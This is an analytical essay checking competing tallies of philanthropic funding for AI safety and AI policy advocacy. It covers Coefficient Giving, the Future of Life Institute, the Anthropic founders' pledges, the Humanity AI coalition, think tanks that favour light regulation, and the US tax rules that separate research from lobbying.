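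According to InfluenceWatch, the institute reported income of $624,714 for 2023, nearly all from one person, and covered its remaining deficit from Buterin's donation. The accounts, however, show contributions of $4,874,714 for that year. The difference is exactly $4,250,000, a round number that would fit a payment back to the institute from whichever body now holds the money. If so, one gift appears as three entries, with $665.8 million arriving in 2021, $372.7 million leaving in 2022 and $4.25 million returning in 2023, and adding them together would give a total of $1.04 billion.

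The institute spent about $5 million a year on its own programs, including its campaigns and policy work, which is less than 1% of the gift. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt argues that journalists who cover the institute's lobbying should mention that it received more than half a billion dollars. That seems fair, because readers would want to know that the institute can afford to campaign for decades. But the size of the gift only shows how much the institute could spend on advocacy. Buterin's intentions aren't a reason to count the gift as advocacy money either, since Future of Life Institute's *Finances* calls it "large and unconditional".

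### The $1 billion in politics

In November 2025 David Sacks, then still at the White House, drew on Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, reported his argument that a network of effective altruist billionaires had manufactured distrust of AI in the United States with "propaganda money". As evidence, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

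The description of the money changed along the way. In Roytburg's account of Weiss-Blatt's research, the donors had put more than $1 billion into efforts to "study or mitigate" existential risk, which could include research as well as publicity. More than half of that was Buterin's gift, most of which the institute had not spent on its own programs. Supporting Sacks's claim would require knowing how much the donors spent on persuading the public and showing that the spending worked. The poll can't show that the spending worked, because China and the United States differ in many ways besides these donors' spending.

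Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Fortune that AI had enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on managing them. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson addressed the purpose of the grants and did not dispute the amount.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, gave Fortune a more direct answer to Sacks. Adelstein said that most people who worry about AI worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the extinction scenarios that concern the billionaires. This is a decent objection, because if the donors' money had created the public's fears, those fears would probably resemble the donors' own. It isn't decisive, since a campaign about extinction could make people warier of AI in general, and Adelstein offered no survey. Adelstein also said that a risk doesn't become less serious because some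 rich people believe in it, which is true but doesn't affect the total.

### Inside the $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 tally comes to about $2.88 billion. Coefficient Giving accounts for $2.034 billion, a network around the Future of Life Institute for $486.2 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $216 million, Macroscopic for $112.4 million and Schmidt Sciences for $30 million. She left out another $868.4 million as too uncertain. Including it would have raised the total to $3.747 billion, so on this point she was more cautious than a critic seeking a big number needed to be. Her total is also lower than the $3.5 billion in Manifund's Trace database.

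However, some of the $2.879 billion almost certainly had not been paid out by October 2026. Coefficient's row is the clearest example. McAleese's $336 million for the earlier years, plus the funder's own figures of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, comes to $855 million, or $913 million with the higher 2025 figure from Manifund's bulletin. The row's total of $2.034 billion is at least $1.1 billion more. That difference is roughly Coefficient's forecast for 2026 and far more than its public lists showed for that year. The row could instead include grants that McAleese left out, such as those for the effective altruism movement in general, but the difference closely matches the forecast.

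Two smaller rows have the same problem. The $30 million for Schmidt Sciences is the sum of the Manifund bulletin's figures for 2025 and 2026, and the 2026 figure is a guess. Macroscopic's $112.4 million probably includes most of the $100 million that the bulletin used as a ceiling for 2026.

The network row has a different problem, because the institute's $372.7 million of grants in 2022 may have gone to affiliates in the same network. If the row includes money both when the institute received it and when an affiliate did, the 2022 grants should be subtracted. There is a case for subtracting them even if the row includes the money only once, since an endowment that moves between affiliates has not yet paid for any work.

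The table below makes all these deductions. They are estimates, and they depend on the inferences above about how Weiss-Blatt built each row.

| Funder | October 2026 tally | After deductions | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2,034.0M | $1,034.0M | The $1 billion forecast for 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute network | $486.2M | $113.5M | Grants of 2022, if they stayed in the network |
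| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $216.0M | $216.0M | Nothing, as its 2026 recommendations are public |
| Macroscopic | $112.4M | $30.0M | Everything above the 2025 estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $30.0M | $10.0M | The guess for 2026 |
| Total | $2,878.6M | $1,403.5M | |

About half the total remains. A count of commitments should also include the $352 million that Coefficient committed in August 2026. If the network row contains no double counting and unspent endowments belong in the total, another $372.7 million can be added. Those two additions bring the figure to about $2.1 billion. The movement's funders had therefore probably given or promised between $1.4 billion and $2.1 billion by the time Weiss-Blatt published, and the rest of the total was still a forecast.

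None of these corrections brings the total closer to a figure for advocacy, because the $1.4 billion still includes Coefficient's grants for technical research, training and security. The growth from "over $1 billion" to $2.879 billion came mainly from Coefficient's forecast for 2026, much of which is for research, so it is easy to misread as growth in advocacy funding.

### A few donors and many organisations

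Weiss-Blatt's strongest finding is that most of the money she counts comes from Coefficient, and it holds after every adjustment above. Coefficient makes up 71% of her October total and 74% of the reduced one, close to its share of the Manifund bulletin's total for 2025. In a post quoted by Transformer, Coefficient acknowledges that it holds "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urges others to correct its blind spots.

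Some recipients depend almost entirely on one donor. In December 2023, Weiss-Blatt put Open Philanthropy's share of the Center for AI Safety's funding at over 90%. The centre organised the 2023 open letter that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Readers of the letter could reasonably want to know about this dependence, which can be established without adding up funding for the whole field.

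She goes further in Freethink, where she holds Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and the FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations. She also told readers of her map that the ecosystem is "top down" and not a grassroots movement. Adelstein told Fortune that the field is more fragmented and less sinister than she suggests. The two claims are compatible up to a point, because hundreds of groups can share a funder without taking instructions from it, though they can also learn what the funder likes without being told.

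The "top down" account does not fit easily with evidence about how the most radical campaigners are funded. PauseAI US wants a halt to the development of advanced AI, which makes it close to a critic's picture of a doomer lobby. Its executive director, Holly Elmore, has publicly accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder. If she is right, the largest donor does influence which advocates can afford to operate, but by holding back the group with the most far-reaching demands.

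### The $43 billion machine

The Bull Moose Project published its report in late April 2026, according to its *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026* (2026). Pledges account for $37.8 billion, or 86%, of the report's headline total, and the other $5.9 billion is money that the donors had "already deployed".

The largest named part of the $5.9 billion is Coefficient's $3.9 billion in grants, which covers every cause it funds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* describes a similar total, of more than $4 billion, as support for global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community, among other areas. On the figures above, AI work of every kind had received about $855 million by the end of 2025, or 22% of the $3.9 billion. Replacing the $3.9 billion with $855 million reduces the overall total to about $2.9 billion, without any adjustment to the other $2 billion.

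The error grows with Coefficient's giving to other causes. The forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that in July 2026 Coefficient announced $1 billion for GiveWell, which recommends charities that provide things like malaria nets and vitamin supplements. The Bull Moose Project's method would have added that $1 billion to its estimate of the AI machine's size.

The group's publicity went beyond its own summary. Aiden Buzzetti, the group's president, wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the organisations had already spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". The summary lists just over $611 million in political giving, about a tenth of that. Reaching $6 billion would require counting nearly all of Coefficient's health and animal welfare grants as support for left-wing causes.

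Accounts differ even on what the $611 million covers. The summary describes it as the political giving of the whole donor class, with 99.8% going to Democrats and $135 million coming from Moskovitz. The press release applies the 99.8% to donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees, a much smaller group. The New York Post's article on the report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, says the $611 million went to candidates, "dark money groups" and AI safety organisations such as the Future of Life Institute. These accounts can't all be right. If the Post's is correct, some of the "political" money is ordinary charitable giving. If the summary's is correct, the total includes any gift to a Democrat by a donor in the group, even if the politician has never voted on an AI bill.

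Nick Heer, who writes the blog Pixel Envy, criticized both the report and the Post's coverage of it. He points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. Heer compares the report to a conspiracy theorist's board of red string and calls its page on links to China weak. The Post's article also quoted the head of Build American AI without disclosing who funds that group, which is part of the network around the super PAC Leading the Future. The report mentions a "proxy war" without describing itself as part of one, but Heer considers it one side's contribution to a proxy fight over whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets to write AI policy.

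These are good reasons to check the figures, but Heer checks few of them. The group's affiliations don't make the $3.9 billion figure wrong. The Bull Moose Project also isn't simply a voice for the technology industry. In the same quarterly update, it applauds a Texas law regulating app stores and the return of an antitrust bill aimed at large online platforms, and lists a commentary on why technology companies don't act as if everyone hates data centers.

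The report is right that Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient's money, that Anthropic's founders have made very large pledges, and that several of the people involved know one another well. Its claims about policy fellowships come closest to the subject of advocacy. The summary describes programmes funded by Coefficient that placed people in Senate offices, the State Department and the federal standards agency NIST, but it gives no total for them. A total would have been useful, and it would have been far below $43 billion.

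### How a pledge became $37.8 billion

Anthropic's seven co-founders promised 80% of their wealth without naming a sum. The $37.8 billion figure is someone else's estimate of what that promise might be worth.

The calculation appeared in Transformer in March 2026, several weeks before the Bull Moose report. Forbes had estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of Anthropic, and investors had just valued the company at $380 billion, which made each stake worth $6.84 billion. Transformer took 80% of that, $5.47 billion, rounded it down to $5.4 billion, and multiplied by seven to get $37.8 billion. Without the rounding, the total is $38.3 billion. The Bull Moose Project's figure has the same rounding, so it very probably comes from this calculation or a copy of it. Transformer said its total depended on the Forbes estimate being accurate and Anthropic going public at the same valuation, but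 the Bull Moose summary described the result as money that donors had "publicly committed".

In effect, the formula counts a tenth of Anthropic's market value as philanthropy. KQED reported that the company listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. That would raise the figure to about $151 billion if the founders' percentage stakes had not changed, though new share issues will have reduced them somewhat. Others now use totals of this size. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* (2026) refers to "well over $100 billion in philanthropic dry powder" from Anthropic and OpenAI shares. Under this method, the estimate more than tripled between April and November, and it would have done so even if advocacy groups had received no money.

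It could shrink as fast. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people in the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. An 80% fall from $1.5 trillion would leave the founders' pledges worth about $30 billion.

Even at a steady share price, a pledge may take decades to become a gift. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich tend to give modestly or not at all in the early years because they are busy. He and Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, both expect the founders to follow through eventually, but neither gives a date.

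It is equally uncertain where the money will go. Donors who rely on GiveWell or on Coefficient's other funds will pay for bed nets and vaccines, and some organisations working on AI won't accept some donations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Transformer also said groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to receive much of the money, since donors whose wealth depends on AI may hesitate to fund campaigns to stop it.

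The New York Post column *Anthropic’s historic IPO will flood billions to Dems* (Moynihan, 2026) skips this step entirely. It applies the Bull Moose Project's 99.8% figure to founders' pledges "potentially worth over $100 billion" and concludes that the money will go to the Democratic Party. But that figure describes people's past political donations, while the pledges are for philanthropy, and a 501(c)(3) charity may not give money to candidates. The founders could also make political gifts, either from the fifth of their wealth they have not pledged or through groups outside the charity rules, but the size of those gifts can't be inferred from the pledge.

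### Forecasts of $40 billion a year

A still looser figure began to circulate in September 2026. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the Anthropic and OpenAI share listings would create $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor that if the owners spent 10% of that each year, it would come to "$40-ish billion" a year.

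This forecast covers giving to all causes. Berger compared it with four or five Gates Foundations and noted that it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy. The forecast depends on the listings, on share prices afterwards and on a rate of spending that most new donors don't reach. Berger also said that Coefficient had "basically no idea" what would happen, because the donors are individuals who will make their own decisions.

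The share that goes to AI is the largest unknown. Open Philanthropy had given about 12% of its money to AI safety when McAleese counted. At that rate, $37 billion a year would include $4.4 billion for AI. Coefficient expects about $1 billion of roughly $2 billion in total giving to go to AI in 2026, and that rate would raise the estimate to $18.5 billion. The estimates differ fourfold, and neither separates funding for laboratories from funding for lobbyists.

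By the next day, The Next Web had attributed the forecast to Coefficient. Stan (2026), *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, covered Coefficient's grants for AI safety research, and The Next Web's summary of the article referred to Coefficient and "its next $40bn a year". Berger had told Semafor that Coefficient gave about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation in 2025 and would give less than half as much in 2026.

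## How much comes from foundations outside the AI safety network?

The tallies so far leave out most of the large foundations that fund work on AI and society, such as Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. They focus mainly on jobs, civil rights, education and democracy. Groups of them have made two joint pledges on AI, of more than $200 million in November 2023 and $500 million in October 2025. Spread evenly over five years, the second pledge is $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what AI safety funders gave in 2025, according to Manifund's bulletin. Only $18 million of the pledge is easy to trace to named grants, and less than half of that is clearly for policy work.

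### The two pledges

*Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) lists all ten members of the first group. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* does the same for the second, the Humanity AI coalition. Six foundations belong to both.

| | 2023 joint pledge | Humanity AI |
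|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 November 2023 | 14 October 2025 |
| Amount | Over $200 million | $500 million |
| Period | None given | Five years |
| Members of both | Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard | The same six |
| Other members | Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, Open Society, Wallace Global Fund | Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon, Siegel Family Endowment |
| Purposes | Democracy and rights; AI in the public interest; workers; transparency and accountability; international rules | Democracy; education; humanities and culture; labour and the economy; security |

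The foundations did not agree on whether the $200 million pledged in 2023 was new money. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the pledge, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes the money as "collectively committed". In the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition, Vice President Harris to Support Public Interest AI* (2023), the members are joining "to invest" $200 million. But according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, they were "already investing" more than that. Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* also reported that members had begun making grants. At least some of the $200 million was therefore probably already budgeted before Harris's announcement.

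One Ford grant shows how this could happen. Ford Foundation's *Institute for Advanced Study* records $200,000 for a working group on AI policy. Ford approved the grant in the month the pledge was announced, but its start date was in October, so it was evidently under way before the pledge was public. The grant fits the pledge's purposes very well, but Ford's entry doesn't show whether the foundation counted it towards the $200 million.

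Humanity AI has a clearer structure. Its members pay into a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages, and make "aligned" grants from their own budgets in one or more of the five areas. In its launch announcement, MacArthur promises "new investments" but doesn't explain how members should distinguish these from grants they had already planned. Mellon has long funded the humanities and Lumina education, so either could reach a large aligned total by adding an AI component to work it would have supported anyway.

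The two pledges shouldn't be added to make $700 million. The first has no end date, so a grant Ford made in late 2025 could count towards both.

### What Humanity AI has paid for

The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026, giving $8 million to 12 organisations. The total in the title of Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* also includes $10 million that the fund had set aside for a later open call but not yet awarded. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists eight aligned grants. The fund's first awards and these aligned grants total $18 million, all with named recipients.

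The table sorts them by the funders' own one-line descriptions.

| Described purpose | Pooled fund | MacArthur |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative and regulatory engagement | $0.5M | $0 |
| Policy research and discussion | $1.0M | $6.0M |
| Public participation and holding industry to account | $4.5M | $0.5M |
| Journalism, education, arts, data and other research | $2.0M | $3.5M |

The first row is a single grant to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group in Washington. The second covers think tanks such as Brookings, the Council on Foreign Relations and the AI Now Institute. Together, the two rows total $7.5 million, or 42% of the named grants. Some of the sorting is debatable. MacArthur's $1 million to the think tank New America funds a series of international dialogues on AI, which may or may not influence legislation. The largest item in the third row is $3 million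 for AI Civics, a project that will begin with community discussions in public libraries. Someone who counts public campaigns as advocacy might include the whole third row, raising the policy total to $12.5 million.

Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes a coalition trying to reduce technology companies' control over AI. That description fairly summarizes the founders' statements but does not represent the grants well, because they also support an art and memory project and guidance for under-resourced schools.

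The open call may produce more advocacy than the first round did. Humanity AI (2026) invited applications until 21 October for community-led projects in education, labour and the arts, but not in democracy or security. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers three approaches, including strengthening the rules that govern AI's use, for example by organising workers around enforceable workplace standards. The call excludes projects that are mainly research. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million, and the fund prefers to pay early in the grant period.

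The $18 million in named grants is 3.6% of the pledge. At an even pace, members would have awarded about $115 million by early December 2026. Some delay is normal for a new organisation, and according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026), the coalition named its first executive director only in July. The other nine members may also have made many aligned grants, but the coalition's launch, grant and open-call announcements give no running total. These figures are for awards, so the amount paid out could be lower.

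### Tracing the money through grant databases

Searching each foundation's database for AI grants could help fill the gap, but foundations file grants under their own headings, which often don't mention AI. Packard supported the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, in both 2025 and 2026. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* puts the $300,000 for 2025 under "Special Initiatives" and the $150,000 for 2026 under democracy, rights and governance. Ford filed its AI policy working group under "Technology". Gates Foundation's *Partnership on AI* (2026) lists "Data Infrastructure" as the topic of a $114,000 grant for work on an index of AI use.

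Searching for the words "artificial intelligence" instead would bring in many grants that have nothing to do with policy. Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Our Grants* lists $500,000 for AI-assisted emergency dispatch under "Solidarity". McGovern is one of the largest AI donors outside the safety network. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports more than $75 million in 149 grants for 2025, including one to a service that advises small farmers. Similarly, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 local nonprofits, after another $50 million fund the year before. The recipients may spend the money as they like, but the foundation chose them for their work in social services, arts or journalism.

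The Packard grants also show that the two groups of funders are hard to separate. Packard belongs to Humanity AI, but the dialogues deal with the risks that AI safety funders care about most. That $450,000 would fall outside the safety network if grants were counted by donor, but not if they were counted by subject.

Like any regranter, Humanity AI's pooled fund can lead to double counting. MacArthur and the pooled fund both support AI Now, the Pulitzer Center and Data & Society, so matching grants by recipient won't reliably show which entries are duplicates.

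### Groups that favour light regulation

Critics' tallies count only donors who want AI rules. That is reasonable for a total labelled "AI safety funding", but a total for philanthropic money in AI policy should also include charitable gifts to think tanks and campaigns that argue for fewer rules, since these groups talk to the same officials about the same bills. Nobody appears to have published such a total.

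The Foundation for American Innovation reports revenue of around $20 million in 2025, four times its 2024 revenue (FAI, 2026). Foundations and nonprofits supplied 56% of that, or about $11 million, and most of the rest came from industry and venture capital. AI is one of its four largest programmes, but it doesn't give an amount for each, so foundations and nonprofits could have given at most about $11 million for its AI work.

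FAI is also hard to classify. Its backers include the Hewlett and Knight foundations and Stand Together Trust, which is part of the network built by the industrialist Charles Koch. FAI says its donors worry that innovation has advanced faster than the institutions that govern it, a concern that could equally support better regulation or less regulation. Another listed donor, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, pays grants on behalf of Coefficient Giving and many other donors, so a gift under its name could come from an opponent of AI rules or from an AI safety donor.

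The Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that generally opposes broad AI regulation, reported revenue of $7.1 million in its 2024 return, according to Civic Intelligence, an online index of nonprofit filings. Part of that money pays for work on subjects other than AI, such as energy. The institute's head of AI policy and its energy policy lead jointly wrote its submission on the federal AI Action Plan, *Comment on Request for Information* (Chilson and Smith, 2025).

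Larger groups publish even less about their AI spending. DeSmog's *The Koch Network Is Pushing Trump to Accelerate AI, Documents Show* (2025) describes how Americans for Prosperity, which Koch's network funds, urged the government not to hinder AI and complained about more than 800 state proposals to regulate it. The group spent over $157 million on the 2024 elections, but DeSmog gives no separate figure for AI. Counting the full amount as AI money would repeat the Bull Moose Project's mistake of counting Coefficient's malaria grants. DeSmog also reports that the Mercatus Center, where the former White House AI adviser Dean Ball was a fellow, has received millions of dollars from a Koch foundation, but doesn't specify how much was for AI.

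Pledges on this side can turn out to be smaller than first claimed too. The "abundance" movement wants to remove obstacles to building housing and energy projects, among other things, and some of its supporters apply the same thinking to technology. Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, examined a claim that three donors had committed $260 million a year to organising for the movement. An organiser replied that the figure was an estimate and that actual grants were probably closer to $40 million. One of the three donors was Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, so dividing donors into supporters and opponents of AI rules would not work here either.

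A charitable total should exclude Build American AI, the nonprofit offshoot of Leading the Future, because an industry group's advertising budget is better compared with corporate lobbying. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that the group need not disclose its donors. Its head oversaw a $10 million advertising campaign for a federal law to override state AI rules, according to Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*. For the same reason, the total should exclude the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and groups with undisclosed donors, a figure from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). That sum includes Anthropic's money, so it isn't a total for opponents of regulation.

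### How the AI safety share changes

The table starts with the $566 million that Manifund's bulletin lists for AI safety funders in 2025, then adds the other sums one at a time. It counts Humanity AI's pledge as $100 million a year.

| Added to the total | Amount | Running total | AI safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety funders | $566M | $566M | 100% |
| Humanity AI, one year of the pledge | $100M | $666M | 85% |
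| FAI, gifts from foundations and nonprofits | $11M | $677M | 84% |
| Abundance Institute, revenue in 2024 return | $7M | $684M | 83% |
| McGovern Foundation, AI grants | $75M | $759M | 75% |
| OpenAI Foundation, 2025 community fund | $50M | $809M | 70% |

The second row depends heavily on how the pledge is counted. Counting only the $18 million in named grants gives an AI safety share of 97%, while comparing the full five-year pledge with one year of AI safety grants gives 53%. The share should rise in 2026, because the bulletin forecasts $1.85 billion from AI safety funders. With another $100 million added for Humanity AI, their share would be 95%.

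The share was probably lower in 2023. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's total grants for the field by that year at $330 million. Adding the $200 million joint pledge gives $530 million, and Open Philanthropy's grants are 62% of that. However, this compares several years of past grants with a pledge that has no stated period.

All these shares describe AI giving in general. For policy work alone, the AI safety share could be much smaller, because so much safety money pays for technical research. Coefficient's job advertisements pointed to at least $50 million to $100 million a year from its US policy team. If 42% of Humanity AI's $100 million a year went to policy, the same share as in its named grants, that would be $42 million, and FAI and the Abundance Institute could together add up to $18 million. On those assumptions, AI safety money would make up between 45% and 63% of the total.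 Including policy grants from other AI safety funders would raise that share, and including the missing Koch network figures would lower it.

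## Should a research grant count as advocacy?

Estimates of AI policy advocacy funding depend heavily on whether they include grants to think tanks, university centres and fellowships. Advocacy is defined by its purpose, so much of the dispute is about whose intention matters. A foundation may fund a study because it hopes for a law, while the economist who writes the study only wants to know the answer. Critics usually judge a grant by what the funder hopes to achieve, but its treatment under US tax law depends mostly on what the grantee writes and how the grantee uses that work.

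### What funders hope research will do

Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* begins with an example of research that led to a law. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the spread of nuclear weapons. Ash Carter and colleagues wrote a report for it on the Soviet arsenal, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". Carter stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with the senators' aides. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads.

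Carter, quoted in a footnote, recalls that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the report may only have sped up a law that was coming anyway.

The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, offered the story as an inspiration for its AI grants. It said it funded both research on AI governance and "practice and influence", meaning work to get companies and governments to adopt good ideas. It listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020, with a guess at how much of each supported governance. The guess was over 90% for 22 grants, under 35% for 11, and in between for the other four. These guesses don't separate research from influence, so the list doesn't show how much the funder spent on influence.

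Some of the grants were for "research and advocacy" together, in support of goals the funder already favoured. One goal was better ways to ensure that advanced AI systems are reliable, and one of the works the funder paid for was by Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and colleagues. The subject is technical, but Flournoy is an obvious choice of author mainly if the work is meant for Pentagon officials.

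Research grants also fund the experts legislators hear from. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million ahead of its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. In September 2023, CSET's director testified to a Senate panel alongside Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank Open Philanthropy also funded. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

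A funder can affect policy without dictating conclusions, by choosing which questions a well-staffed institution studies. CSET told Politico that it has complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and RAND said strict guidelines stop funders from influencing its analysis. Both statements could be true even if funders affect policy in this way.

### Reasons to leave research out

Most AI safety research isn't about government. Coefficient's $157 million for technical safety in 2025, for example, funded work on AI systems themselves. A rule that counted any research a senator might later cite would classify all of this work as advocacy, along with much of academic economics and computer science.

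The same finding can also help either side. The economist Daron Acemoglu has predicted that AI will raise productivity by only about 0.66% over ten years. A supporter of regulation could use that to argue that slowing AI down would sacrifice little economic growth, and an opponent could use it to argue that fears about AI are overblown.

Open Philanthropy was unsure which policies to favor. It wrote that tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. It called this problem "sign uncertainty" and illustrated it with a hypothetical $1 million grant. If the grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, its expected value is 40 units, or $25,000 per unit. If it also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls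 to 20 units, or $50,000 per unit. A funder that reasons this way has reason to fund research before campaigns.

This defence was stronger in 2020 than it is now, because the funder then had no concrete list of goals to promote. By 2025 it was hiring advisers for advocacy work, so it presumably had specific goals in mind.

Even policy research can be far removed from lawmaking. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, complains about this in his 2025 series *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He ranks work by how many steps separate it from changing AI companies' incentives. Legislators and regulators are at level 0, the advocates who press them at level 1, people who draft bills for the advocates at level 2, people who comment on or suggest policies at level 3, and theorists at level 4. He puts a 73-page RAND paper on whether AI could cause human extinction at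 level 4 or beyond, because it mostly recommends more research and doesn't ask any particular official to act.

### How tax law separates research from lobbying

US tax rules let a charity take sides on a bill without reporting the cost as lobbying if it does so in a fair study. The rule, set out in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, applies to charities that have opted into the fixed formula for lobbying limits.

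Under these rules, a message to a legislator or legislative aide is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public generally counts as lobbying only if it also encourages people to act, for example by giving a senator's phone number. "Specific legislation" can include a proposal that nobody has introduced yet. "Nonpartisan analysis, study, or research" does not count as lobbying, even if it endorses a bill.

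A study can count as "nonpartisan" while arguing for one side if it gives a "sufficiently full and fair exposition of the pertinent facts" for readers to reach their own conclusions. The charity can't send it only to people interested in one side, and the study can't directly urge readers to contact legislators. The Congressional Research Service's *501(c)(3) Organizations* notes that the same phrase appears in the rule on which charities count as educational. For that rule, the tax authorities add a "methodology test" of how an organisation argues, regardless of what it argues for.

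The regulation illustrates the exception with invented cases, most of them about pesticides:

| Case | Within the exception? |
|---|---|
| A report weighs the costs and benefits of pesticides and calls for prompt regulation | Yes |
| A fact sheet supports pending bills and leaves out contrary evidence | No |
| A balanced study supports a Senate bill and names undecided senators | Yes |
| The same study tells readers to write to those senators | No |
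| A funder with no position pays a professor, who writes a balanced book opposing pending bills | Yes |
| Two television programmes take opposite sides, one on Thursday evening and the other at 7 on Sunday morning | No |

A think tank could publish a paper recommending a bill to license large AI models, give the paper to committee staff and report no lobbying, as long as the paper deals fairly with the case against licensing.

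The charity can lose the exception if it later uses the study in a campaign. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity spends $5,000 on a report about illegal drugs, keeps copies at its office, and then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter asking them to contact legislators. The $5,000 counts as lobbying because the charity prepared the report mainly for the campaign. If it first sends the report to universities and newspapers, only the costs of the mailing and the letter count. The rule covers only research costs paid in the six months before the campaign use, and it doesn't apply to direct lobbying. For this reason, Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) advises charities to think carefully about later uses.

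The test works well for finding a minimum, because money that fails it has paid for an attempt to influence legislation. But much advocacy passes. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the exception as a way to "maximize their advocacy while minimizing their lobbying expenses". A charity that takes this advice is doing what Alliance for Justice itself calls advocacy, but its lobbying total won't include that work. The total also leaves out technical advice that a committee requests in writing.

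### Four hard cases

Redwood Research is an alignment laboratory that does technical work, but its Ryan Greenblatt has also estimated how much political effort would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He tentatively put the risk at about 45% with something like today's level of effort and about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, uses those figures to argue for talking to more policymakers, and notes that Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller reduction. The estimate is policy research, and an advocate found it useful, but neither fact is a good reason to count Coefficient's grant of more than $70 million to Redwood as advocacy.

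In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $5.5 million for research on risks from advanced AI. Politico reported that Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network that same month and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He described it as "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document wasn't final.

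Sending congressional aides a proposed law that the sender favours has the basic elements of direct lobbying. The proposal could still fall within an exception if it set out the facts fairly, or if a committee had asked for it in writing. The April grant probably didn't pay for much of the document, which was already circulating that month. It makes sense to enter the grant as policy research and count any staff time spent promoting the proposal as advocacy.

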